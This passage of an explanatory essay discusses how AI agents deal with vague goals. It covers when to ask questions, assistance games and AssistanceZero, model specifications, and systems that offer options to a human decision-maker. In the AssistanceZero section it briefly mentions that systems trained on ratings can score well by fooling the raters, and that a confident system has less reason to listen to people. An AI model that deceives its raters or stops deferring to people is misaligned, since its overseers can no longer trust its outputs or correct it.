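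The system might also find the answer itself. If reading her old emails raises its confidence to 98%, the expected loss falls to 80 cents and the question is no longer worth asking. The Claude Sonnet models in *Ambig-SWE* similarly explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

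Models can also take into account how much their questions burden the user, if someone tells them. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive. It asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking questions raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the executive, so it gained more per question when it asked fewer.

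An answer can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues gave agents missing information at fixed points in their work. On MCP-Atlas tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the information and 80% of the time when they had it from the start. The success rate was 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 44% when they learned it halfway through. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but agents that received it after 90% of the work succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. Some of these figures are based on a small number of tasks.

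Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of the shop system's actions depend on its guess about the invoice, an answer that was worth $4 at the start is now worth at most $1.60, which is less than the cost of asking.

When agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway through a task is late to ask about its goal, but an agent can't ask all its questions at the start either. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The best policy is probably to ask about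 the purpose before starting and about details as they come up.

The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the shop system estimates a 99% chance that its guess is right when the chance is 90%, it calculates an expected loss of 40 cents from guessing and pays the invoice without asking. Lowering the cost of a question won't help much if the system is overconfident.

### Treating the objective as unknown

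In an assistance game, a person and a system act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the system starts out uncertain about its objective. Alan Fern and colleagues described such games in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Both try to maximise the usual discounted sum of rewards. Each reward depends on the current situation, the person's action, the system's action and a hidden quantity θ, which stands for what the person wants. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises them as it watches her. Asking a question is just another action, so the system needs no separate rule for it. A question is worth asking whenever the answer is likely to add more reward than is lost by asking.

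Suppose the shop system thinks it equally likely that the owner cares about the pensioners and that she cares only about profit. It cancels the newspapers, and she reorders them by hand. If an owner who cares about the pensioners would do this 90% of the time, and one who cares only about profit 20% of the time, the chance that she cares rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach avoids two faults of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A system trained on people's ratings can score well by fooling the raters, but in an assistance game the reward depends on θ, regardless of what the person believes. Rating replies one at a time also discourages the system from asking questions, because a question is rated lower than an answer that looks finished.

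They also describe two obstacles. To choose well, the system has to consider every objective the person might have and everything it might learn later, which quickly becomes too much to compute. It also needs an accurate model of how people behave. If an owner who cared only about profit would have reordered the newspapers 80% of the time, perhaps because of a contract with the distributor, the probability in the example should have risen only to 0.53.

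A deeper objection is that someone has to supply the list of possible objectives and their initial probabilities. If the list contains nothing about pensioners, the system will never conclude that the owner cares about them. Another is that the system has less reason to listen as it becomes more certain, which is dangerous if it is certain of the wrong thing. The most important objection for vague instructions is that the theory assumes the person knows θ. The system can't find out what the owner wants from her dairy if she doesn't want anything in particular.

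Laidlaw and colleagues tried to overcome the computing problem in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. The person has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

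An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next moves, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of a house with about 200 actions. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the simulated person needed about 158 actions.

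Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. This is good evidence that a system can learn a detailed objective by watching. But the assistant could only move and place or remove blocks, so it couldn't ask questions in words. The player's goal was also precise, because a plan the assistant couldn't see specified every block of the house. A player who only wanted "something cosy" would have been a harder test.

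### Rules and judgement as standing guidance

A user can't answer every question, so AI companies also write guidance that applies to all requests. In the 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic mostly explains the values it wants Claude to have and leaves Claude to weigh them, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. It ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. It also separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that users can change.

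Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days, and a customer asks for one on day 31 because she was in hospital. A rule gives the same answer every time, and the owner can easily check whether the system followed it. A system that uses its judgement can take her hospital stay into account, but another model, or the next version of the same one, might decide differently.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to favour one value over another, and comparing the responses of twelve leading models. It found that the models' specifications contained contradictory principles, ambiguous passages, and guidance too coarse to separate a good response from a mediocre one. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were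 5 to 13 times as common.

This supports the view that long documents leave many cases unsettled, and it gives developers an easy way to find those cases. But the researchers designed the scenarios to force a choice between values, so the results don't show how often ordinary users run into such conflicts. Disagreement between companies' models also needn't mean that a document is faulty, since the companies may want different things. The study found that model families differed consistently in which values they put first, so when the guidance doesn't settle a case, a user gets whatever priorities a particular company's training produced.

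AI systems need both broad and specific guidance. Anthropic's earlier experiment found that one broad principle could replace specific ones fairly well in training, but Yang and colleagues' results show the risk of relying on unstated expectations when a model changes. A shop owner who cares a great deal about refunds should write down her refund rule, but she can probably trust the model to choose the tone of an email to the dairy.

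### Options for a person to choose from

Written guidance doesn't help much when the owner doesn't know what she wants, so Drexler's preference for systems that offer options applies. He distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. People will hand over tactical decisions, such as financial trades, because speed can be decisive. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, allow more time, and may have ambiguous criteria. He sees little pressure to hand these over, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

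The system can draw up the list without a single scale of value by dropping any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Suppose one plan for the shop earns $9,000 and keeps 90% of the regular customers, a second earns $12,000 and keeps 70%, and a third earns $8,500 and keeps 85%. The third plan is worse than the first on both, so the system leaves it out. The owner then chooses between the other two, and nobody has to decide in advance what a regular customer is worth. This method would also keep a balanced plan that no fixed weights on profit and service would select.

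Drexler expects the process to include questions and explanations, and he expects models of what people usually approve of to supply the standard features by default. Someone under pressure can choose quickly by scanning a short list and going with her gut feeling. She can also approve a strategy and let the system act quickly within it, for example by switching dairies at once after a third delivery of sour milk.

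The person who chooses a plan still depends on the system that draws up the list. When there are many criteria, few plans are worse than another in every respect, so few can be ruled out and the system has to decide which ones to show. Drexler answers that developers can train AI advisers to predict the results of each option without rewarding them for getting an option accepted. He admits that competition may still favour systems whose proposals are appealing for bad reasons.

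Ngo's point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* about the chief executive who can't improve on the advice also applies here. Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will keep their authority because handing over increasingly important decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, unless they are very confident that the system shares their preferences.

Whether the owner can improve on the system's advice depends largely on what she wants. If she wants only the highest profit, the best plan is a question of fact, and her choice adds nothing if the system predicts profit better than she does. Ngo's argument is strong for goals of this kind, such as "maximise shareholder value". But if she has to decide how much profit to give up for the pensioners, no forecast contains the answer. There is no right answer until she chooses, so the system can't be better at choosing than she is.

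That doesn't guarantee that she will keep choosing. If she accepts the first option every month for two years, she may reasonably conclude that reading the list wastes an hour. A competitor who lets his system decide saves that hour from the start. The owner could choose only when the options differ in ways she cares about, but then the system has to recognise which decisions those are. Agents need much the same judgement to decide whether to ask, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed almost two-fifths of the gaps in its database tasks, where every gap had a definite answer.
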